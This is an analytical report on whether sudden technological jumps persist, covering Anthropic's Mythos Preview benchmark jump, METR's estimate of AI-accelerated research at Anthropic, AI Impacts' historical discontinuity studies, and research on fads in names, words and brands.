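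Even if the conversion is correct, Mythos Preview could be above the trend for Anthropic's models but on the trend for the industry. Anthropic compared it with its own earlier models, while the usual trend on Epoch's index follows the best models from any company. If Anthropic had been behind its rivals, a large jump could have only brought it level with them. That would matter to an investor in Anthropic, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect faster progress across the industry.

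The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a weakness in other software. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step network attack, and the model became the first to complete every step, in at least one of ten attempts. However, Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* describes some of the cyber evidence as compatible with both an on-trend model and one several months ahead.

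Another test used a machine-learning problem whose solution had never been published, so neither model could have memorized it. Mythos Preview found four of the five key insights and Opus 4.6 found two. This supports the view that the gain wasn't confined to familiar benchmarks, although it is only one task and its answers were unusually easy to check.

### Three possible causes

The cause of a jump affects what a forecaster should expect from the next models:

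| Cause | What to expect next |
|---|---|
| A much larger model | Progress resumes at about the old rate from a higher level, or pauses while growth in computing power returns to its trend |
| A new method | Later models keep the gain, including smaller ones, and the rate rises only if researchers can keep improving the method |
| AI speeding up research | The rate rises, and can rise again as better models do more of the research |

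Size probably explains part of the jump. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, and Anthropic charged about five times as much for it. Price is only a rough guide to size, but the jump wouldn't have required a huge increase in size. At the eighteenfold yearly rate from the earlier example, five months of progress is equivalent to using about 3.4 times as much computation.

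Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guessed that Anthropic had used about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train the model. Forecasting AI Futures pointed out that this was roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. Anthropic may still have been above its own trend.

After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that human researchers had made the advances it could identify, without much help from the AI models available at the time. It kept the details secret. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff said the model had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

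Anthropic also noted that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the jump couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's technical staff said in a poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Forecasting AI Futures describes this as an informal Slack poll with 130 responses. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI assistance was very unlikely to be worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast.

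Even a true fourfold gain wouldn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A simple model is

speed of progress = (researcher productivity)^*α*

where *α* is between 0 and 1. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an *α* of about 0.4. Anthropic thought that doubling the speed of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than its staff had reported. If we take that as fortyfold, *α* is about 0.19, and the fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

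By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain. That would make progress 2.7 times as fast with Greenblatt's *α* and 1.6 times as fast with Anthropic's. The disagreement about *α* matters as much as the threefold rise in the reported gain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort.

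Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect of coding agents without relying on opinions (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

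### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff had much better evidence when they spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the late summer and fall of 2026. They also conducted about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

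The figure of 1.9 mentioned earlier, which comes from benchmark scores, depends on several choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

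METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's contribution alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the speedup but wouldn't account for why it had lasted so long.

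Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the evidence could have given competitors a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

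In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation, that Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's models would keep improving at the new rate, but there would be no reason to expect the rate to rise further.

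This is a serious alternative. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, yet the company's internal index shows progress since August 2025 only a little faster than Epoch's trend since late 2024. But Anthropic's acceleration seems to have grown. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7, and METR later reached 1.9 by including newer internal models. A single change of slope would have kept this ratio roughly constant, though METR's interval is wide enough that random error could explain the whole rise.

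The dispute has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress doubles its earlier rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In April the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, though with less confidence than for any previous model. In November, Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argued that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

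### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored about one point above the old trend line, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend. This score couldn't show whether Anthropic's best models had fallen back to the trend, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of models and never took the record from Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8, released on May 28, did not surpass Mythos Preview either.

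Mythos 5 followed in June and was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. If Anthropic's best score had then stopped rising, the earlier trend line would have reached Mythos Preview's score by about September.

On dprkay's redrawn chart, the line through the Mythos models rises by 27 to 29 points a year, about twice the old rate, and Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are close to that line. The Opus models had been catching up with the Mythos models quickly, perhaps because Anthropic could train them on a Mythos model's outputs. Their progress suggests that Anthropic can now get similar performance without a Mythos-class model, which is some evidence that the jump wasn't only a matter of size.

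The jump therefore lasted through the following half year, but it is harder to say how much of the later progress was a continuation of it. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview fitted the data quite well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. Applying this to Anthropic's old trend puts its best models about nine months ahead of that trend by early October, with the April jump accounting for five of those months. METR's estimate, which assumes no separate jump but progress at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, puts them about eleven months ahead.

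## What became of sudden jumps in the history of technology

Half a year of later models is too short to show whether a jump in AI will still matter in twenty years, but older technologies have much longer records. AI Impacts searched 38 trends for sudden jumps, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers wanted to know how common jumps are, so they didn't classify them by whether their effects lasted. But they described the clearest cases in enough detail for a reader to work out what happened next.

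### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes starting with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Many came from questions on Facebook and Quora or from people hoping for a reward the group had offered. Others came from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers looked for data on related measures. If told that fishing hooks suddenly became stronger, they might have looked up the strength of hooks, the cost of hooks per year, and how many fish one hook could catch. By late 2019, they had yet to start or finish examining about fifty suggestions.

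They then estimated how fast each measure had been improving before each new record, and calculated

discontinuity = (new value − previous value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the previous value

In their example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new development has now taken it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

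The researchers treated some trends as exponential, meaning growth by a constant percentage. Two units a year is a third of a percent of 600. If the measure had been growing by that percentage, the rise to 800 would be a discontinuity of about 81 years. The discontinuity is zero if a sudden rise only makes up for lost time, as when a measure stands still for a century and then rises at once by the amount expected for that century.

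A *large* discontinuity is a jump equal to at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. A *robust* one is a jump that one of the researchers judged to be a clear break from a well-established trend. Many jumps were not counted as robust because the earlier data were so noisy or sparse that the new record could have fitted a plausible trend.

| | Ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
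|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can break several records. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic counts as a discontinuity in the trends for both passengers and military payloads. Grace thought that further checking might change one or two of the robust events, but would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three.

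### What followed ten large jumps

The ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities are the best cases for asking whether jumps last. In the table below, a jump counts as lasting if the ability it introduced remained available and people were using it or building on it twenty years later. These judgments are this report's own reading of the histories, not a finding by AI Impacts.

| Event | Measure that jumped | What followed | Lasted? |
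|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Pyramids more than twice as tall within about a century, then no higher record for nearly 4,000 years | Yes |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | Years of losses, and no larger ship for about forty years | No |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Failure after about a month | No |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Continuing telegraph service | Yes |
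| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | Dismantled by the German army | No |
| Nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Airliners nearly three times as fast by 1945 | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | The world's busiest motor-vehicle bridge in 2016 | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | A lasting change in warfare | Yes |
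| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | A lasting change in warfare | Yes |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | Further records within a year | Yes |

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. According to Grace, it seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. He designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. It was slower than similar ships on the Atlantic route, its cargo holds were never full, and after it hit a rock, it was too big for the usual repair methods. Its owners sold it in 1864, and it then laid telegraph cables.

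The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles into the air. To get that range, its designers accepted a small payload, a barrel that needed frequent replacement, and accuracy good enough only to hit a city. Germany built it to frighten Parisians and dismantled the guns at the end of the war. In the altitude data AI Impacts compiled, the next jump came in 1942 from the V-2 rocket.

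The 1858 cable failed for a different reason. People clearly wanted it, and crowds in New York celebrated its arrival. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Then the insulation deteriorated and the cable stopped working. The public lost confidence, and the project's leader, Cyrus Field, needed until 1864 to raise enough money to continue. In 1865 the crew lost a cable at sea after laying more than a thousand miles of it. The *Great Eastern* laid the successful one the next year. Someone judging the transatlantic telegraph in 1860 would have had good reason to call it a failure, though it succeeded six years later.

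Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles had much larger effects together than either would have had alone. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful. Long-range missiles then cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Diplomatic communication was still slow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to a history quoted in Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The two countries agreed to set up a hotline the following year.

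Seven of the ten jumps lasted by this criterion, but two of the seven are doubtful. The superconductor clearly led to better materials, which raised the record temperature for superconductivity from about 90 to 125 kelvin by 1988. The histories don't cover how much people used those materials, so the jump may not have lasted in practical use. The Djoser pyramid started a century of taller pyramids, but it's hard to say what "use" means for a tomb. If we count both as failures, five of the ten jumps lasted. If we instead count both as lasting and treat the two telegraph cables as one project, the total is seven of nine.

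Even if these ten cases were independent and chosen at random, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 40 and 89 percent. The cases also include only sudden arrivals, with no gradual ones for comparison.

The *Great Eastern* and the pyramids also show that a long-standing record is a poor sign of lasting impact. Sempere measured the *Great Eastern*'s jump in length as 41 years because nobody built a longer ship until 1899. But a record can stand because nobody needs to beat it. Researchers beat the superconductor's record almost at once because they found the new materials so promising.

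### Important technologies without a clear jump

Printing may have been a sudden jump, but the evidence is limited. Johannes Gutenberg developed his press around 1439, and according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe then fell from about 104 years to 43. The data show a discontinuity of 180 years in 1500, but they include only one point per century before then, and they also show discontinuities of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200. The price of books in England fell sharply after Gutenberg, but it had also fallen around 1350, possibly because paper was replacing parchment. Prices before 1450 come from only 32 records.

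Faster growth can matter more than a one-time jump. At the old growth rate, book production would have risen about sevenfold in 300 years, compared with about 126-fold at the new rate. A jump worth 100 years of the old growth would only have doubled production, and the faster rate would have added more than that after about 70 years. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* credits printing with the Reformation, the spread of Renaissance ideas and the scientific method, though other causes surely contributed to all three.

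Penicillin also had a larger effect than its measured jumps suggest. Reported syphilis cases in the United States fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, but AI Impacts found that the largest change, in 1944, equaled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. That rate came from three years of data. Deaths were already falling quickly around 1940, before American companies had made enough penicillin to treat ten people.

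The cure rate didn't jump either. The previous treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients could complete it. If it cured 85 percent of them, as one early result suggests, it cured about 85 of every 100 patients who started, compared with about 23 for the old treatment. The researchers hadn't checked that the two cure rates used the same definition, so the comparison is rough. Even a fourfold improvement might not have been a break from the trend, because the arsenic drugs had been a huge advance over mercury a few decades earlier. Penicillin is still the usual treatment, as WABE's *Surge in syphilis cases drives some doctors to ration penicillin* reports.

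Historians disagree more about Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which separated cotton fibers from seeds. The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* describes a boom in cotton growing that led to a massive increase in slavery, contributed to the expulsion of Native American tribes from their lands, and helped bring about the Civil War. US cotton exports rose from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*.

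AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* reports that the gin put the amount of cotton one person could process in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, but doesn't consider this result robust because the historical claims were unreliable. It also finds that cotton production was growing rapidly before the gin's invention in 1793 and continued on a similar path afterward. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but some growers used older foot-powered gins for at least sixty more years, partly because Whitney's damaged the fibers.

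The gin could have made a substantial difference even though the growth rate didn't change, because growth might otherwise have slowed as planters ran out of workers skilled at using the older machines. The production data also start in 1790, which leaves only three years before the gin for comparison. The question may stay open for some time because very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself, according to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*.

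The closest example to today's AI is AlexNet, a neural network that entered an annual image-labeling contest in 2012. It mislabeled 16.4 percent of the images, while every other team got at least 25 percent wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, say the AI boom of the 2010s came from discoveries by teams that included Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, where AlexNet was built. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at only three years of progress at the earlier rate, or four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal.

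AlexNet couldn't have produced a ten-year jump in the raw ImageNet error rate. The best error rate in the first contest, in 2010, was 28.2 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. It fell by about 2.4 percentage points the next year. A ten-year discontinuity in 2012 would have required eleven years of progress in one, or about 26 points, but the error rate was already below 26 percent. A ten-year cut-off is also very demanding when AI improves as fast as it does now. At 15 ECI points a year, meeting it would take a sudden gain of 150 points, more than seven times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

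Computer chess improved so steadily that Grace described a data point from 2008, four years ahead of the trend, as eye-catching. Programs still came to beat every human player, and serious players now use them to prepare for games. These five histories show that a technology can have a lasting impact without a clear jump. People suggested most of these technologies for study because they were famous, so the histories can't show how often gradual developments last.

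### Jumps and faster growth

Some of the best evidence that jumps matter comes from changes in growth rates. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She wrote that if this relationship is real, a discontinuity greatly raises the chance of further fast progress.

Since 20 trends had a discontinuity and 18 had none, we can work out most of the comparison:

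| | Trends with a sharp change in growth rate | Trends without one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one discontinuity | 14 or 15 | 5 or 6 |
| No discontinuity | 0 or 1 | 17 or 18 |

At least 70 percent of the trends with a discontinuity also had a sharp change in growth rate, compared with at most 6 percent of the others. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The airspeed record was rising by 16 miles an hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at that rate. After that, the record rose by 129 miles an hour a year.

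Grace warned that this was a quick observation, that her numbers might be a bit off, and that someone should check the pattern before relying on it. One good reason for caution is that a change in growth rate can look like a jump when data points are far apart. Suppose a measure rises by 2 units a year, then speeds up to 20 just after one data point. If the next data point is ten years later, the measure will have gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. The formula gives a discontinuity of 90 years, though the measure never jumped.

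The study's rules make jumps more likely to coincide with faster growth. When growth seemed to have sped up, the researchers generally waited until the third data point before using the new rate, so a lasting acceleration could produce two discontinuities in a row. Some of the overlap must come from this method, but nobody has measured how much.

Even a genuine jump may not have caused the growth that followed. After the argon flash produced a jump in light intensity in 1943, growth in intensity rose from about half a percent a year to an average of 90 percent a year over the next 65 years. But most of that progress came from lasers, a different technology. The change in growth rate may still be useful to a forecaster, who only needs to know that fast progress is likely to continue, but it's weaker evidence for an investor deciding whether to buy a company that makes argon flashes.

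Growth can also speed up and then stop. Builders took about 7,000 years to raise the record height of structures from 5 to 13 meters, and then about a century to go from the 62.5-meter Djoser pyramid to a 146.5-meter pyramid. They didn't beat that height by more than 20 percent until the Eiffel Tower.

### Why single features jump more often

AI Impacts also sorted the trends by what they measured. A *feature*, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but isn't the whole point of a product. A measure of performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker can process in a day, is closer to the product's purpose.

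| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other measures | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

An engineer can greatly improve one feature by giving up others. Germany got the range of the Paris Gun this way, and Brunel got the size of the *Great Eastern*. It's harder to improve a product's overall performance suddenly, because several features have to get better together, or at least not get much worse. People also put more effort into the measures they care most about, so they may already have made the easy improvements. Grace raised the effect of effort as a question for future research but hadn't tested it.

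Part of the difference could come from measurement. Features such as height and weight are easy to record, while the overall value of a product is hard to measure even today. Only three of the 38 trends tried to measure value, taking costs into account, and none of those three had a discontinuity. The researchers might have missed jumps because the data were so poor.

Nuclear weapons show that a jump in one feature can have enormous effects. AI Impacts estimated that their explosive power for a given weight jumped by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but found no clear improvement in power for a given cost. Weight mattered because an airplane had to carry the bomb. Improving a feature generally makes the most difference when that feature has been holding users back. Airplanes had lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, and the length and side effects of syphilis treatment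 had kept patients from completing it. Few shipping companies had needed a ship five times larger. An AI benchmark that tests one narrow skill measures something closer to a feature than to overall performance, so a jump on it matters most if the lack of that skill has kept people from using AI.

### How the choice of cases affects the figures

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a large, robust discontinuity, and on average such discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend. Both figures would probably be lower for technologies picked at random, because the sample favors trends that were likely to contain jumps. The link between discontinuities and growth rates may also be inflated, because someone searching for abrupt graphs will find graphs with sudden bends as well as sudden jumps.

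The share of jumps that lasted may also be too high, because people are more likely to suggest events that mattered. They may remember a spectacular failure like the *Great Eastern* as a curiosity, but there must have been many duller failures.

The number and size of the jumps also depend on the growth curve assumed. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth and counted eleven jumps in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships and six in their displacement. With a hyperbola, which steepens toward a particular date, they would have counted none. They estimated the *Great Eastern*'s jump by comparing the ship with these warships, so changing the curve also shrinks that jump, from around 400 years to 11 or 13.

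In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere found the same problem in record times for traveling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth cut the record by 31 hours. That was one year ahead of the trend if we assume the record falls by a fixed number of hours each year, but 27.5 years ahead if it falls by a fixed percentage. Under the first assumption, travel times would eventually become negative, so the second makes more sense here.

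Sempere later tried to avoid the bias toward likely jumps. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged each one, mostly after reading its Wikipedia entry. He thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably hadn't. He judged that 12 of the 50, or 24 percent, had a big one. He guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust discontinuities, and so estimated that about 8 percent of technologies had such a jump.

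An AI Impacts researcher replied that this estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high. The group had studied seven of the technologies Sempere thought had a big jump and found a large, robust discontinuity in three of them, slightly more than a third. But some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, were so broad that they would likely contain a jump even if jumps were rare, so the researcher thought the underlying rate could be substantially lower. Sempere considered three out of seven or eight close enough to a third, given the small sample.

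This sample gives a better idea of how often successful technologies have jumps, but it can't show whether jumps predict success. Wikipedia's editors had little reason to include technologies that failed, so nearly all 50 had some lasting importance, whether or not they had a jump. Many of the jumps also came long after the technology began, so a gradual start doesn't rule out a later jump. Excluding printing, Sempere found that jumps came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later.

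Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at about 30 percent, though he said he hadn't calculated this in a principled way. That was well above his estimate for other technologies, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been such a jump. One reader objected that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its loss, so any jump came from OpenAI's decision to spend more. A jump in spending can still have lasting effects, as it did with the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and built the first nuclear weapons. But a forecaster who sees a jump in spending should ask whether anyone will keep spending at that level.

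Another reader thought the distinction was almost useless, because a historian who digs enough can make nearly any development look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. The reader suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond to them. Europeans developed large ships over centuries, for example, but the ships reached the Aztecs without warning.

Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed over the jumps in this way, and gave radar as an example. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. It also met the reader's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it.

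## Whether fast uptake or novelty predicts persistence

Histories of technology leave out most failures, but records of baby names, newspaper words and scientific papers include many things that never caught on. Researchers have used these records to study whether things that catch on quickly also last, and whether unusual ideas become influential. These questions are easy to confuse because a breakthrough can be both popular and unusual. Tastes that spread fast tend to fade fast. Unusual research is more likely to become influential, but it often takes longer to do so.

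### Names and dogs

First names are useful for studying popularity because governments record them for millions of children and companies rarely promote them. *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (Berger and Le Mens, 2009) analyzed more than 100 years of first names in France and the United States and found that names that caught on quickly fell out of use sooner. Parents also gave these names to fewer children in total, so the faster rise did not make up for the shorter life.

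Berger and Le Mens also found that expecting parents were more reluctant to choose a name that had recently become more popular, even after allowing for how popular it already was. For example, suppose two names are equally common this year, each given to 1 in 200 newborn girls. The first has been that common for decades, but the second was given to only 1 in 1,000 girls five years ago. Parents who worry about fads will be more reluctant to choose the second name.

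Dog breeds follow a similar pattern. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) used American Kennel Club registrations from 1926 to 2005. The correlation between how fast a breed rose and how fast it later fell was 0.53 among 55 breeds, compared with 0.82 among 339 American first names. Squaring these correlations shows that speed of rise is associated with about 28 percent of the variation in speed of decline for breeds and 67 percent for names. But the speed of a decline can be measured only after it happens, so the correlations don't show how many breeds or names stay popular.

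Acerbi and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people copy each other's preferences as well as their choices. If many people already want something, they get it quickly once it appears. Soon many owners have it without especially wanting it. These owners are less inclined to copy anyone, so others copy them, and the preference dies out. People then drop the thing itself. The more people want it at the start, the faster each stage happens.

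In their simplest model, giving something to many people at the start, for instance through a sale, doesn't make it last if too few of them want it. Purely random copying doesn't produce the correlation. A model in which high-status people abandon whatever the masses adopt produces it, but can't explain choices that stay common for generations, such as the names Mary and John.

### New words in the New York Times

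Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, covered a much wider range of successes and failures by following all 662,868 words that first appeared in the New York Times archive between 1990 and 2006, including "iPod", "Napster" and many misspellings. Only about 3 percent ever received ten or more mentions in a year.

Their model predicts a word's mentions from its counts in the previous two years, whether it had just risen or fallen, its age, and the popularity of other words. They fitted it to all the words, then to only the 977 that had passed 54 mentions in a year and later dropped below seven. To see how much the choice of words matters, we can compare what the two versions predict for two words that each had 100 mentions last year, one up from 70 and the other down from 130.

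| Words used to fit the model | Coefficient for a recent rise | Next year's mentions of the rising word, compared with the falling one |
|---|---|---|
| All new words | −0.238 | 45% fewer |
| Words that became popular and then faded | +0.111 | 23% more |

The full archive suggests that a rise in popularity usually reverses, although a researcher who studied only famous fads would conclude that popularity builds momentum. The positive coefficient for famous fads was only weakly significant. Misspellings that appeared once don't explain the negative coefficient for the full archive, since Denrell and Kovács got similar results after excluding words mentioned only once. But they allow that momentum may be real for things that are already popular, because people have to notice something before they can think of it as fashionable. That possibility matters for AI products because the ones that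 investors and commentators discuss are nearly always popular already.

Denrell and Kovács also suggest that new users may be more likely to quit than established ones, an explanation that doesn't depend on people avoiding fads. Suppose 40 percent of new users quit each year, compared with 10 percent of the rest. A product that has just grown from 70 users to 100 has at least 30 new ones and will lose about 19 people. A product that has grown from 99 to 100 may have only one new user, in which case it will lose about 10.

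### The dispute over saturation

Bentley and Ormerod (2009), in *Traditional models already explain adoption/abandonment pattern*, accepted the pattern in baby names but argued that no special psychology was needed to explain it. In standard models of diffusion, a product spreads until everyone who might want it has it. If a product appeals to a million people and gains 200,000 of them a month, it reaches them all in five months. At 20,000 a month, it takes more than four years. The faster product's sales therefore collapse sooner, even if nobody thinks it's a fad.

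Berger and Le Mens (2009) replied that a good fit wasn't enough, because a key assumption of these models doesn't hold for baby names. One obvious difference is that new parents arrive every year, so a name doesn't run out of potential adopters as a washing machine can.

Later work hasn't settled the cause. *The Diffusion Dynamics of Choice* adapts a marketing model of innovative goods to first names and fits thousands of them in France, the Netherlands and the United States. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) get the same symmetry between rise and fall from a model in which names spread like an infection, with delay and memory. If several models can produce the pattern, a good fit can't show which is right.

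The cause matters to a forecaster because these records count new choices. When parents stop giving babies a name, the people who already have it keep it, and a fall in registrations of a dog breed doesn't mean that owners have given up their dogs. The closest equivalent for an AI product is a fall in new subscriptions, not a fall in use. Suppose an app could appeal to 12 million people. If 10 million sign up in its first year and 2 million in its second, new subscriptions fall by 80 percent, while total use may rise by a fifth.

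### One test on commercial products

In *Why Tastes Lose Popularity and How to Prevent It*, Rackowitz, Veseli and Clement (2021) say there is little research on how brands and products lose popularity. They measured the popularity of clothing brands by German Google searches from 2004 to early 2020. For each brand, they fitted one straight line to up to two years of searches before the peak and another to the searches after it. Across 163 brands, those that rose faster also tended to fall faster, and the speed of the rise accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in the speed of the fall.

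The effect was stronger for brands with prominent logos, as we'd expect if people drop a brand when others they don't want to be associated with start wearing it. But it also appeared with fairly discreet logos. It was weaker for very popular brands, and price made no significant difference.

Rackowitz and colleagues left out any brand whose searches peaked within a year of the end of the data, because they needed time to measure a decline. A brand that had risen fast and was still at its peak in 2020 therefore couldn't count against the pattern, which limits what their result can show about persistence. Searches are also an imperfect measure of use, since someone who already owns a jacket has little reason to look it up.

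None of these studies followed apps or other technologies. Denrell and Kovács suggested studying online applications, because researchers might be able to track every product, including those nobody wanted.

The evidence is also mostly about tastes that people use to express their identity. Parents may reject a name because too many others have just chosen it, but few accountants would reject a program for that reason, and they might prefer a widely used one because their clients can open its files. The studies are more relevant to AI features that other people notice, such as a recognizable image style, than to an AI system that checks invoices.

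### The hype cycle

The best-known theory of how interest in a technology changes is the hype cycle, from the research and consulting firm Gartner. In it, early excitement peaks, disappointment follows, and the technology then recovers and settles into steady, productive use. When enthusiasm for a technology drops, people often cite the cycle as a reason to expect a recovery.

The newspaper data support only the first half of this story. Of the words that reached at least ten mentions in a year, 67 percent later fell to zero, more than chance would explain. When Denrell and Kovács simulated words whose mentions varied randomly around a constant rate, only 47 percent of those that reached ten mentions fell below a tenth of their peak, which is a smaller drop than falling to zero. But most of the words weren't technologies, and the researchers didn't report how many recovered.

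Attention can also fall while use keeps growing. As Denrell and Kovács note, the business press may rarely mention an established management practice that many firms still follow. A chart of news stories would then show a peak and a long decline because the practice had become ordinary. To test the hype cycle, a researcher would need to list technologies before knowing which succeeded, then measure attention and use separately for many years. None of the studies above did this, so we can't tell from them how many technologies go through the whole cycle.

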